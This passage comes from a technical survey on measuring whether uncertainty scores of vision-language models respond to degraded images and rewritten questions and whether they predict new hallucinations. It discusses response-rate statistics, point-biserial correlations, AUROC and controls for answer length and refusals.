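The uncertainty in URR depends mainly on the number of items. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of items. With p = 0.5 and n = 150, the standard error is 0.041, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.08. With ten items, the interval is about ±0.3, so the 0.6 in the example could easily be due to chance. Narrowing the interval to ±0.04 would take 600 items.

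Wang and colleagues count a perturbation as above the noise level only if the whole interval for its URR lies above the interval for the noise. If both intervals have a margin of 0.08, the URR must exceed the noise level by about 0.16. This rule produces few false alarms but will miss many real, modest rises.

### Results on VLM-UQBench

Wang and colleagues applied the rule to 328 settings. Each setting is one perturbation family on one dataset with one model, averaged over perturbation strengths and three scores: lexical similarity, DegMat and LUQ. They also repeated the comparison with fresh draws. Either draw can serve as the "before" score, so there are two counts of settings that pass, plus a stricter count of those that pass with both draws.

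| Perturbation | Settings | Above split-half noise | Above fresh-draw noise | Above it both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 168 | 117 (70%) | 112 | 95 |
| Text | 120 | 61 (51%) | 61 or 62 | 51 |
| Cross-modal | 40 | 16 (40%) | 10 or 14 | 7 |

The order is the same with every reference, but the cross-modal count drops by more than half with the strictest one. These counts cover three scores but not semantic entropy, which usually detected poor inputs best on open models.

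The families differ more from one another than the three types do. This table gives the strict URR for some families on the same four models. Flash is Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Pro is Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Family | Qwen | Gemma | Flash | Pro | Settings above noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 22 of 24 |
| Pixelation | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 21 of 24 |
| Brightness | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 8 of 24 |
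| Subjective rewrite | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 22 of 24 |
| Invalid rewrite | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 16 of 24 |
| Typos | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 9 of 24 |
| Evidence removed by image | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 12 of 24 |
| Evidence removed by question | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 3 of 8 |
| Ambiguous rewrite | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 1 of 8 |

Subjective rewrites and Gaussian noise raised the scores in nearly every setting, while typos did so in fewer than half and ambiguous rewrites in only one. Questions about opinion tend to get longer and more varied answers, which can raise all three scores even if the model is no less sure of what it sees. The high URR for subjective rewrites may therefore be partly due to freer wording in the answers.

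URR can be low because the alteration didn't make the input harder for the model, which is not a fault in the score. On CLEVR, heavy typos turned only 3% to 5% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers from right to wrong, so there was little reason for its scores to rise. The same typos turned 20% to 39% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers from right to wrong, and its URR for typos was 0.66.

A score's response also depends on the model. With image perturbations, the response exceeded the noise level in 35 of 42 settings for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and in only 20 for Gemma 4 12B. With text perturbations, it did so in 22 of 30 settings for Qwen and in 9 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers cannot assume that a score's response on one model will be similar on another.

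Wang and colleagues did not measure a noise level for the scores designed for images, so these are best compared with their matched controls. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, BICR had a median URR of 0.83 across the image perturbations, against 0.72 for the same probe without the penalty. VAUQ had 0.71, against 0.76 for entropy with nothing hidden, so hiding part of the image made the score respond less often to image damage, even though it slightly improved detection on the VizWiz photographs.

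### Results of the two controls

The first control checks whether the scores rise after any edit at all, using small changes that should preserve the answer. This table gives the tie-corrected URR, averaged over all four agreement scores.

| Model | Unchanged input | Answer-preserving edits | Harmful perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
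| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The URR for answer-preserving edits was within 0.02 of the noise level on every model, and these differences are smaller than their margins of error of about 0.03. On Gemma, the small rise came entirely from paraphrases and punctuation changes, which had a URR of 0.56, compared with 0.50 for the image edits. This fits Huy and colleagues' evidence that answers vary more with wording than with small changes to the image.

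The second control uses CLEVR questions edited to be ambiguous, which can be verified from the scene graph, and pairs each with an edited question that still has one answer. On Gemma 4 12B, the ambiguous questions had a URR of 0.789 and their partners 0.510, a difference of 0.279 (95% interval 0.195 to 0.355). On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the values were 0.875 and 0.593, a difference of 0.282 (0.215 to 0.348). Editing a question raised Qwen's score on more than half of the items even when the question stayed unambiguous, so comparing 0.875 with 0.5 instead of 0.593 would have exaggerated the effect of ambiguity by about a third.

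The results on the Gemini models are less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a difference of 0.220, but its output limit cut off some answers to the ambiguous questions. On the 50 pairs with no cut answers, the difference was 0.085, with an interval from −0.086 to 0.235. On attribute questions, 79% of its sampled answers to the ambiguous version mentioned several objects, so part of the rise may come from differently worded lists. Wang and colleagues excluded Gemini 3.8 Flash because its output limit cut off most answers to the ambiguous questions.

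### Whether the scores or the rewrites cause the weak cross-modal response

The low cross-modal count could mean that agreement scores are bad at detecting a mismatch between question and image, or that the rewrites rarely created one. The second explanation remains possible because nobody checked whether people would find the rewrites ambiguous.

Several results suggest that the problem lies in the ambiguous rewrites. The scores responded strongly on Qwen and Gemma when the scene graph guaranteed the ambiguity. On the same models, semantic entropy also separated VizWiz photographs that people had labelled as ambiguous from clean ones, with AUROCs of about 0.8. Among the cross-modal perturbations, the ambiguous rewrites passed in 1 of 8 settings, while darkening the evidence in the image passed in 12 of 24, about the same share as text perturbations.

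Even a fair number of successful rewrites could go unnoticed. Suppose a quarter of the rewrites create an ambiguity as effective as the one on CLEVR, and the rest change nothing. URR would then rise by a quarter of 0.28, or 0.07, which is less than the margin of error with 150 items.

But the CLEVR control is the easiest case for an agreement score. In a photograph, a model may pick the most prominent object each time, and the overconfident internal representations that Huy and colleagues describe would also make its answers too uniform. The VizWiz results are consistent with this explanation, since cross-modal items were the hardest to detect for eight of nine models.

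In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested eight uncertainty scores on 12 vision-language models, using 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images such as scans and X-rays. They replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct", which then became the right answer. Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model. It fell by less than 7 points when they kept the correct option and added the "none" option as a distractor. When the correct option was replaced, average uncertainty rarely rose to match the drop in accuracy, and for some combinations of model and score it fell.

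The scores can be partly defended because the models answered only 34% to 47% of the original questions correctly. On most questions, then, their preferred option was already wrong and remained on the list after the change. The score had no obvious reason to change on those questions, and they dilute any rise on the others. An analysis limited to questions that the model first answered correctly would be more informative. Still, an uncertainty score should reveal when a model loses its correct option and chooses a wrong one just as firmly.

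The evidence therefore does not support the claim that the scores failed on the ambiguous rewrites, but it does not rule out that they miss mismatches in general. To help settle this, people could check whether each rewritten question fits more than one object and whether the answer differs between those objects. Researchers could then compute URR separately for the items that meet both conditions.

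### Stated confidence on degraded images

Studies of confidence on degraded images usually report averages instead of URR. Averages show whether confidence falls as far as accuracy, but not how many scores changed. An average can fall because every score changes slightly or because a few change a lot.

Borszukovszki and colleagues tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. They applied Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression to the images at five severities, and asked the models for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%. The test had 36 easy questions about everyday photographs and 29 hard ones about scenes in Japan. For another 13 questions, the models had to count objects and give a range they were 95% sure contained the right number. The researchers checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

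On the easy questions, accuracy slipped as the damage increased, while confidence stayed fairly stable. Average confidence exceeded accuracy for every model and corruption at every severity. In one example, GPT-4 Vision correctly noticed a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With moderate noise added, it reported nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence. This would be a tie under URR. In other cases confidence changed, but not enough. As a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto became more blurred, Claude's answer changed to Lake Como in Italy, but its stated confidence never fell below 60%.

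To measure the trend, Borszukovszki and colleagues fitted a straight line to calibration error against severity. They report R², the share of the variation that the line explains:

| Questions | Combinations of model and corruption | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Gemini with noise | 0.93 |
| Easy | Claude with noise | 0.88 |
| Easy | The other seven | 0.11 to 0.58 |
| Hard | All nine | 0.68 to 0.95 |

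Each line has at most six points, so an R² below about 0.66 could easily arise by chance. The evidence that calibration worsens steadily is therefore fairly good for hard questions, but for easy ones it comes only from adding noise to the input of two models. On the counting questions, the 95% ranges contained the right number less than a quarter of the time in most conditions, even when the input was undamaged, so damage could not make them much worse.

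The models sometimes refused to answer when an image was badly damaged, and Borszukovszki and colleagues excluded those cases when calculating accuracy and confidence. This makes the models look less responsive to the damage than they were, because a refusal is the most cautious reply possible. GPT-4 Vision refused most often on blurred images and hard questions, and it was the best calibrated of the three models.

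### Stated confidence against token probability

Researchers can compare a model's stated confidence with its token probabilities only if both are available. Ferdous compared them in two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, using food photographs with four possible answers. The study used six types of damage that imitate flaws in phone photos: compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt, and loss of resolution. Each type had three levels of severity, and the two models gave 3,800 answers in total.

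Qwen's stated confidence hardly moved in any condition, but its accuracy stayed at 0.87 or higher for five of the six types of damage, so steady confidence was roughly appropriate in most of those conditions. The only severe test was the darkest setting, where Qwen's accuracy collapsed while its confidence barely changed. In the same setting, SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42, and its average token probability fell from 0.935 to 0.838. SmolVLM's stated confidence could not be compared because it gave a usable number in only one of 15 trial attempts.

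Ferdous acknowledges that Qwen's confidence may have been nearly constant partly because of the prompt template. The template included a sample reply with a confidence of 85, close to the 87 to 90 that Qwen gave on average.

A follow-up makes the collapse in accuracy look less certain. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, repeated the test with the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model and a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter one. In the darkest setting, the smaller model was right 60% of the time, compared with 22% in the first study. The follow-up gave credit for correct replies that ignored the requested format, which may explain part of the gap. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, we can't assume that the fall from 99% to 22% is typical of low light.

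The larger model's token probabilities clearly responded to the damage. Ferdous set a fixed threshold at which the model would answer 90% of the clean photographs. In the darkest setting, it would answer only 39% of the same photographs. Its uncertainty must therefore have risen on at least 51% of them, and probably on more, since a score can rise without crossing the threshold. With the strongest glare, the model would answer 44%, so its uncertainty rose on at least 46%.

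The larger model's stated confidence was much less informative than its token probability. The model gave a confidence number every time, but in the three low-light settings the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was only 0.51 to 0.56. Token probability still had an AUROC of 0.89 in the darkest setting. Using a larger model therefore improved the internal score but did not make stated confidence reliable, although the evidence comes from one model family and about 100 photographs.

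Compressing a model can also weaken its uncertainty score while barely reducing its accuracy. When Ferdous stored the smaller model's weights with 4 bits each instead of 16, accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points, but the average AUROC of token probability fell from 0.95 to 0.80. A developer should therefore run the test on the exact version users will get.

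## Measuring whether the rise predicts new hallucinations

An uncertainty score can rise after nearly every perturbation and still rise most on items that the model continues to answer correctly. To test for this, Wang and colleagues use the Hallucination Consistency Coefficient (HCC), the correlation between the change in an item's score and whether its answer went from right to wrong. For each item, ΔU is the score on the altered input minus the score on the clean one. H is 1 for a correct-to-wrong transition and 0 otherwise. Then

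HCC = (mean ΔU where H = 1 − mean ΔU where H = 0) / s · √(n₁n₀/n²),

where s is the standard deviation of all the score changes, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of items with H = 1 and H = 0, and n is their total. This is the ordinary Pearson correlation for the case where one variable takes only the values 0 and 1, which statisticians call the point-biserial correlation. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that scores rose more, on average, where new errors appeared.

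### Computing HCC

Take the ten blurred photographs from the previous section and suppose that the model's answers to the first four went from right to wrong.

| Items | Score changes | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Four new hallucinations | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, −0.3 | 0.30 |
| Six others | 0.2, 0.0, 0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.10 |

The standard deviation of all ten changes is 0.286, so

HCC = (0.30 − 0.10)/0.286 · √(4 · 6/10²) = 0.34.

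Pairing each of the four new hallucinations with each of the six other items gives 24 pairs. The hallucination has the larger rise in 17 of them, so the AUROC of the score change is 17/24, or 0.71.

The fourth item lowers HCC and the AUROC the most. Its score fell by 0.3 although its answer became wrong, as happens when a model becomes confident in a wrong answer. Without that item, HCC would be 0.76 and the AUROC 0.94. A single item has less influence in a larger test, but a result based on only four new errors is fragile no matter how many unchanged answers the test includes.

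HCC does not measure the share of errors that a score would catch. A developer who flagged every item whose score rose by at least 0.3 would catch three of the four new hallucinations and raise one false alarm, but could not work out those counts from an HCC of 0.34.

### Which items count

Wang and colleagues exclude any item where the model declined to answer the altered input, because a refusal is neither a right answer nor a hallucination. They keep items that the model answered wrongly on the clean input and set H = 0 for them.

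Keeping those items can make a score look worse than it is. If damage makes the model less sure of an answer that was wrong from the start, a rise in the score is reasonable, but HCC counts it as a rise without a new error. If the photographs with changes of 0.2 and 0.4 in the bottom row were such cases, removing them would raise HCC from 0.34 to 0.49 and the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.75.

The choice matters less in the real data, where the typical test had 29 initially wrong items and removing them raised the median HCC only from 0.14 to 0.15. The version restricted to initially correct items is still preferable for a developer, because an answer that starts out wrong cannot become a new error.

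### Why HCC depends on how common errors are

Two scores can separate new errors from other items equally well and still have very different HCCs, because the correlation also depends on the share of items that flip. Luck and Hutson (2020), in *Nonoverlap proportion and the representation of point-biserial variation*, give the relationship in a form that translates to

HCC = d · √(p(1 − p)) / √(1 + d² · p(1 − p)).

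Here p is the share of items that flip, and d is the distance between the two group means, measured in within-group standard deviations. The results below assume that d is 1 and that the changes in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread.

| Share of items that flip | HCC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.76 |

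Conversely, the same correlation can correspond to different AUROCs, depending on the relative sizes of the two groups. *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d* gives the example of a correlation of 0.25. The group means are 0.52 standard deviations apart if the groups are equal in size, but 1.18 apart if the split is 95% to 5%. Under the same normal assumption, the AUROC would be 0.64 with equal groups and 0.80 with the 95% to 5% split.

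HCC can be well below 1 even when the ranking is perfect. Suppose the score changes, taken together, are normally distributed, and the new errors are exactly the items whose scores rise most. The AUROC is then 1, but HCC is only about 0.8 if half the items become errors and 0.58 if a tenth do.

Luck and Hutson discuss a correction that computes the correlation as if both groups were the same size, which gives d/√(d² + 4). The AUROC also does not depend on group size and is easier to interpret, but it does not reflect how far the scores moved. A rise of 0.01 on every new error and no rise elsewhere would give a perfect AUROC. It is therefore best to report both measures, along with the number of new errors.

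### Which perturbations cause new errors

The share of items whose answer flips from right to wrong varies widely in VLM-UQBench. The table shows the percentage of audited CLEVR items that flipped, taking the median across seven models.

| Perturbation | Attribute | Counting | Existence | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 32 | 47 | 35 | 16 |
| Darkening | 9 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Brightening | 28 | 24 | 18 | 13 |
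| Cutout | 20 | 28 | 7 | 18 |
| Gaussian noise | 24 | 36 | 14 | 13 |
| Pixelation | 14 | 25 | 10 | 7 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 35 | 28 | 11 | 16 |
| Solarization | 57 | 27 | 48 | 14 |
| Shuffled phrases | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Typos | 6 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

Blur and noise hurt counting most, probably because a model can often still name the colour of a smeared object but may be unable to separate it from its neighbours. Shuffling phrases had very little effect. Solarization has the highest rates for attribute and existence questions, but these are the least reliable numbers in the table because inverting the colours can make the original answer key wrong.

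The models varied widely around the medians. Salt-and-pepper noise turned 40.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attribute answers from right to wrong and 52.8% of Qwen3.8-27B's, but only 13.4% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

These percentages are shares of all the items in a question type, including those the model got wrong before any perturbation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78% of the clean attribute questions correctly, so salt-and-pepper noise made more than half of its right answers wrong. Relation questions seem robust in the table mainly because the models got so few of them right to begin with. Qwen3.5-9B answered 16 of the 56 relation questions correctly, and blur flipped 15 of them. As a share of initially right answers, the median loss to blur was 47% for relation questions, close to the 51% for attributes and 52% for counting. The loss for existence questions was 36%, perhaps because a guess between "yes"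 and "no" is right half the time.

### How well the scores track the errors

Wang and colleagues computed HCC in 1,902 settings, each combining a score, a model, one of ten perturbations and one of four question types. Another 18 settings have no HCC because darkening caused no new errors in the relation questions on two models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.8-27B.

HCC was significantly positive in 693 settings (36%), meaning that its whole 95% interval lay above zero, and significantly negative in 115 (6%). In the remaining 1,094, the interval included zero. If the scores had no connection with new errors, about 48 intervals would lie above zero by chance, so the connection is real. But it is weak, because the median AUROC of the score change was 0.60. In a typical setting, there was only a 60% chance that the score rose more for a new hallucination than for an answer that stayed right.

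HCC and AUROC agree here. When 20% of items flip, an HCC of 0.15 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.61, so rare errors alone do not explain the low correlations. HCC was significantly positive in even fewer settings, 522 of 1,837 (28%), when Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition of hallucination that counted only answers stating a wrong attribute, a wrong number, or a wrong "yes" or "no".

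No perturbation family did well. The share of significantly positive settings ranged from 24% for solarization to 46% for cutout. Solarization's last place is consistent with the doubts about its labels.

The next table covers only items that were initially correct. On these items, 643 settings were significantly positive and 105 negative. "Level" is the score on the altered input alone.

| Score | Median HCC | Positive / negative settings | AUROC of change | AUROC of level |
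|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.17 | 96 / 5 of 278 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.14 | 95 / 4 of 278 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| DegMat | 0.17 | 105 / 7 of 278 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| LUQ | 0.22 | 113 / 4 of 278 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Sequence probability | 0.21 | 61 / 7 of 158 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.20 | 57 / 6 of 158 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.24 | 70 / 5 of 158 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
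| P(True) | 0.01 | 40 / 21 of 158 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| PMI, library version | −0.12 | 6 / 46 of 158 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Most of the 105 significantly negative HCC results come from two scores, the library version of PMI (46) and P(True) (21). For the other seven scores, HCC was significantly negative in only 38 of 1,586 settings.

PMI did much better when computed with a text-only model, as its formula requires. Wang and colleagues had stored this version for three models, where its median HCC was 0.30 and the AUROC of its change was 0.68, the highest in the study. The library version had a median HCC of −0.15 on the same settings. The text-only version may do better because damaging an image pushes the model towards answers it would have given without the image, and PMI measures this. Nobody has tested this explanation, and three models are too few to settle the ranking.

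A score's rank at detection is a poor guide to its rank at tracking. LUQ was the worst of the four agreement scores at separating poor VizWiz photographs from clean ones on most models, but changes in it tracked new errors best. The gaps are small and the photographs and scenes differ, so these results don't justify preferring LUQ, but they are a reason to choose a score for each job by its results on that job.

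The median AUROC of the score change also differed between models. It was 0.63 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.55 on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The median of 0.66 on Gemini 3.8 Flash depends on answers that the model's output limit cut off.

### Score change against score level

For eight of the nine scores, the level predicted new hallucinations better than the change did. Across all settings, the median AUROC was 0.69 for the level and 0.60 for the change. The exception was P(True), which was at chance by both measures.

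A deployed system can usually measure only the level of uncertainty, not the rise, because when a user sends a blurred photograph, there is no clean version to compare it with. The AUROC of 0.69 is therefore more relevant to a developer who wants to flag answers, and the low HCC understates how useful the scores are in practice. An AUROC of 0.69 is still modest, because almost a third of the time, an answer that stayed correct after the perturbation is scored as less certain than one that became wrong.

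The change in the uncertainty score shows whether the score responded to the perturbation's effect on an item. A high score on an item where the model newly hallucinates might only mean that the item was hard all along.

### Scores designed for images

Scores that alter or inspect the image did not track new errors much better than simpler scores did. Each cell below gives the method's median HCC, then its matched control's median HCC.

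| Method and control | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image damage | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text damage | LLaVA-1.5-7B, image damage | LLaVA-1.5-7B, text damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Uncertainty / semantic entropy | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.01 / −0.02 | 0.00 / 0.02 | −0.05 / −0.02 |
| VAUQ / entropy with nothing hidden | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.10 / 0.09 | −0.02 / −0.01 | 0.02 / 0.06 |
| BICR / same probe without the penalty | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.07 / 0.02 | 0.07 / 0.06 |

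These methods' results are not directly comparable with those of the nine general scores, because this run used every strength of damage and included question edits that can change the correct answer. Hiding the important patches of an image added almost nothing over hiding the same number of random patches. On Qwen, VAUQ had a median of 0.18 for image damage, and the random version had 0.19. BICR's link with new errors was weak despite an unusual advantage, which was that Wang and colleagues trained its probe on CLEVR questions of the same kind as the test items, though never on the test images.

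For text damage, the evidence on LLaVA is limited because only 4.3% of the altered questions produced a new error. For BICR on LLaVA, HCC was significantly positive in 30 settings and significantly negative in 20, so its sign depended on the perturbation and the question type.

Two other scores often rose when the input was perturbed, but their rises only weakly tracked new hallucinations. Response SVAR, which treats low attention to the image as uncertainty, rose on 84% of Qwen's items in the median image setting but had a median HCC of 0.10. The other score, from a method called Dropout Decoding, translates the model's internal representation of each image patch into probabilities over words and averages how spread out they are. It rose on every item in the median image setting, but its median HCC was 0.02.

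### Why the link is weak

Neither the change in the uncertainty score nor its level predicts new hallucinations well, and the change does worse than the level. Four explanations are plausible, but not all of them account for both results.

Some settings were certainly inconclusive because they had too few new errors. In 597 of the 1,902 settings, fewer than ten answers went from right to wrong. With nine new errors among 100 items, an AUROC of 0.60 has a margin of about ±0.20, so a test of that size would miss most real but modest links. Small counts cannot explain all the inconclusive settings, because even if all 597 had been inconclusive, HCC would have been significantly positive in only 693 of the other 1,305, or 53%. Small counts also make an AUROC noisy without pulling it towards 0.5, so they do not explain the median of 0.60. A developer needs roughly 50 new errors and 75 unchanged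 answers to distinguish an AUROC of 0.60 from chance.

**Samples that agree on a wrong answer.** Agreement scores miss errors that every sample repeats, like the ten "brown" answers about the red kettle. There is good evidence that models make such errors, but most of it comes from text. Tan and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's internal states, and even that probe detected these errors less well than ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.79 instead of 0.92 on science questions. Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. Ding had no record of the exact model versions, however.

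For images, the closest evidence is Ferdous's low-light test, in which token probability barely fell as accuracy collapsed. A model's stated confidence can also barely change when something other than the image changes its answer. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), models answered again after seeing assertions from supposed peers. Many answers changed, but no model's average confidence changed by more than 0.079 in any condition. In one condition, Gemini 3.8 Flash's average went from 0.982 to 0.978.

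It is unclear how much of the weak link in VLM-UQBench comes from repeated errors, because Wang and colleagues do not report how many new errors had ten matching samples. The CLEVR results suggest that repeated errors are not the main cause. Tan and colleagues found that such errors hurt semantic entropy about twice as much as token probability, so if they dominated the CLEVR results, the agreement scores should do worse than the token-probability scores. But the AUROCs of their levels are nearly the same, at 0.70 to 0.73 for agreement and 0.71 for token probability. This comparison is rough, since the token-probability scores cover only the open models. Agreement among answers can still be useful in general. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* reports that answers that stay the same after small edits to the image or question are much more likely to be correct.

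Repeated errors would make both the change in the uncertainty score and its level weaker predictors, so something else must explain the gap in how well they predict hallucinations. The remaining two explanations concern the subtraction used to calculate the change.

**Noise from two measurements.** Every agreement score contains some luck from the sampling, and subtracting one from another combines the luck of both. If the two errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the error doubles. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, a methods paper from outside AI, gives the reliability of a difference as

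ρ_D = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ − 2r)/(2 − 2r),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores and r is the correlation between them. Reliability is the share of the variation that is not noise.

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the lowest rank correlation between two draws of answers to the same VizWiz inputs was 0.72. Wang and colleagues do not report the correlation between the clean and altered scores. If it is 0.5 and each score has a reliability of 0.72, the reliability of their difference is (1.44 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0.44. Noise of that size would shrink a true correlation of 0.23 to the observed 0.15, so removing the noise would still leave a weak correlation.

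Scores computed from the greedy answer involve no sampling, so if sampling noise were the problem, subtraction should lower their AUROC only a little. But the AUROC of sequence probability, one of these scores, drops from 0.71 for the level to 0.62 for the change, nearly as much as semantic entropy's drop from 0.72 to 0.61. The measured sampling noise therefore probably explains only a small part of the gap.

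Some questions are hard even on a clean image, and these may be the ones a model gets wrong when the image is damaged. Suppose a model correctly counts seven overlapping cubes with an uncertainty score of 0.6, then miscounts them after the image is blurred, with a score of 0.7. Its score for the colour of a large sphere in the same image rises from 0.1 to 0.4, but its answer stays right. The score on the blurred image correctly ranks the counting question as more likely to be wrong (0.7 against 0.4). The rise in score ranks it as less likely to be wrong (0.1 against 0.3), because subtracting the clean score removes the information that the counting question was already hard.

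Psychologists know this problem from tasks in which they subtract a person's baseline speed. *The reliability paradox* explains that the subtraction removes stable differences between people, so measurement error makes up a larger share of what remains. In a perturbation sweep, the items correspond to the people.

Difficulty would explain why the level predicts better than the change, and why this holds for scores with and without sampling noise. A direct way to test this explanation is to check whether the clean score alone predicts which right answers will flip. Fazla and colleagues did this on their medical questions and found that the result depended on the model and the type of change. Wang and colleagues do not report this test for CLEVR, so difficulty is the best-supported explanation of the gap but is not established. A developer who has run a sweep already has the clean scores and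 can compute their AUROC without running the model again. If it is close to the AUROC of the level, the score is mostly identifying fragile questions and would have flagged the same items on the undamaged image.

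## Checking for answer length, refusals and scoring errors

An uncertainty score can get a high AUROC for reasons unrelated to uncertainty, and grading mistakes can make it look better or worse than it is. A developer can catch many of these problems by reading a sample of the raw answers and computing a few extra statistics.

### Answer length

A simple first check is to use each answer's word count as its uncertainty score. If the AUROC for word count comes close to that of the real score, the real score may mostly reflect answer length. Wang and colleagues found that, for Gemma 4 12B, answer length alone separated poor VizWiz photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. Length also beat semantic entropy on poor images for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.78 against 0.67) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.84 against 0.72).

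Long answers can raise a score even when the model is no more uncertain about the content. If a model answers "tomato soup" for a clear photograph and writes a full sentence for a blurred one, its sampled answers for the blurred photograph have more words that can differ. Scores designed for images also need to be checked against answer length. On LLaVA-1.5-7B's cross-modal items, answer length had an AUROC of 0.712, slightly higher than VAUQ (0.707) and every other score in that comparison.

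No correction for answer length is needed if answers are about equally long in both groups. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which compares sources of uncertainty in text-only models, plots answer lengths for three types of question. Within each model, the lengths were similar across the three types, so they could not explain the differences in uncertainty.

The VizWiz answers differ more in length, so Wang and colleagues applied two controls. One compares a clean item with a poor one only if their answers have the same number of words. The other uses the clean answers to estimate the expected score at each length, then subtracts it from the score of each answer of that length. For example, if clean 12-word answers typically score 0.6, a 12-word answer to a blurred photograph that scores 0.7 gets an adjusted score of 0.1.

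For each agreement score, they took the lower of the two resulting AUROCs and tested whether it was above 0.60, a threshold they had set in advance for three of the models. The table gives the share of answers that were refusals, then the AUROCs for length alone, then those for the best agreement score after controlling for length. Each AUROC cell lists image, text and cross-modal items in that order.

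| Model | Refusals, poor / clean images | Length alone | Best score after length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8% / 1% | 0.50 / 0.65 / 0.70 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.74 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 19% / 2% | 0.65 / 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.82 / 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% / 0% | 0.71 / 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.85 / 0.70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24% / 0% | 0.74 / 0.76 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.80 / 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rerun | 27% / 2% | 0.75 / 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.82 / 0.67 |
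| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% / 2% | 0.78 / 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.51 / 0.78 / 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51% / 1% | 0.76 / 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.81 / 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63% / 3% | 0.84 / 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.72 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 71% / 3% | 0.87 / 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.77 / 0.77 |

Poor questions remained detectable on all eight models in the formal test, which excluded the Qwen2.5-VL-7B rerun. Poor images remained detectable on five, all but Gemma and the two Gemini 3.1 models. For cross-modal items, only Gemma, InternVL, Mistral and Qwen3.5-9B were clearly above 0.60, and Qwen3.5-9B no longer was under a stricter correction for the number of tests. The scores therefore measure more than answer length for vague questions, but whether they do for blurred photographs depends on the model.

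The 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro is less certain than it looks. Length here means the number of words in an answer cut to 20 tokens. When Wang and colleagues used the full length instead, the AUROC was 0.66, rising to 0.73 when they used only lengths shared by at least five clean and five poor items. The cut also weakens the control on four of the open models (InternVL, Mistral, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B). Between 76% and 99% of their answers reached the 20-token cap, which left little variation in length to control for. InternVL's 0.50 for length alone may mean only that the cap hid a difference in length.

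Developers with few items can use a coarser control. *UMAS* (2026), a study of systems in which several language models work together, sorts answers into four groups by length and averages the AUROCs within the groups. This lowered the AUROC of length alone from 0.66 to 0.56, so the grouping removed most of length's influence but not all. A second test in *UMAS* measures how much a score adds to a classifier that already uses length. On Gemma's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor images, adding the score changed the AUROC by +0.01 and −0.01. On the four open models with capped answers, it added between 0.05 and 0.43, although the gain on Qwen3.8-27B could be due to chance.

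Controlling for length can also remove some of the uncertainty that the score is meant to measure, because a model may write more when it is unsure. The AUROC after a length control is therefore best read as a conservative estimate of what the score adds to a word count. *U-Space* (2026) cites earlier work that removes the length trend from scores but keeps the part that reflects answer quality.

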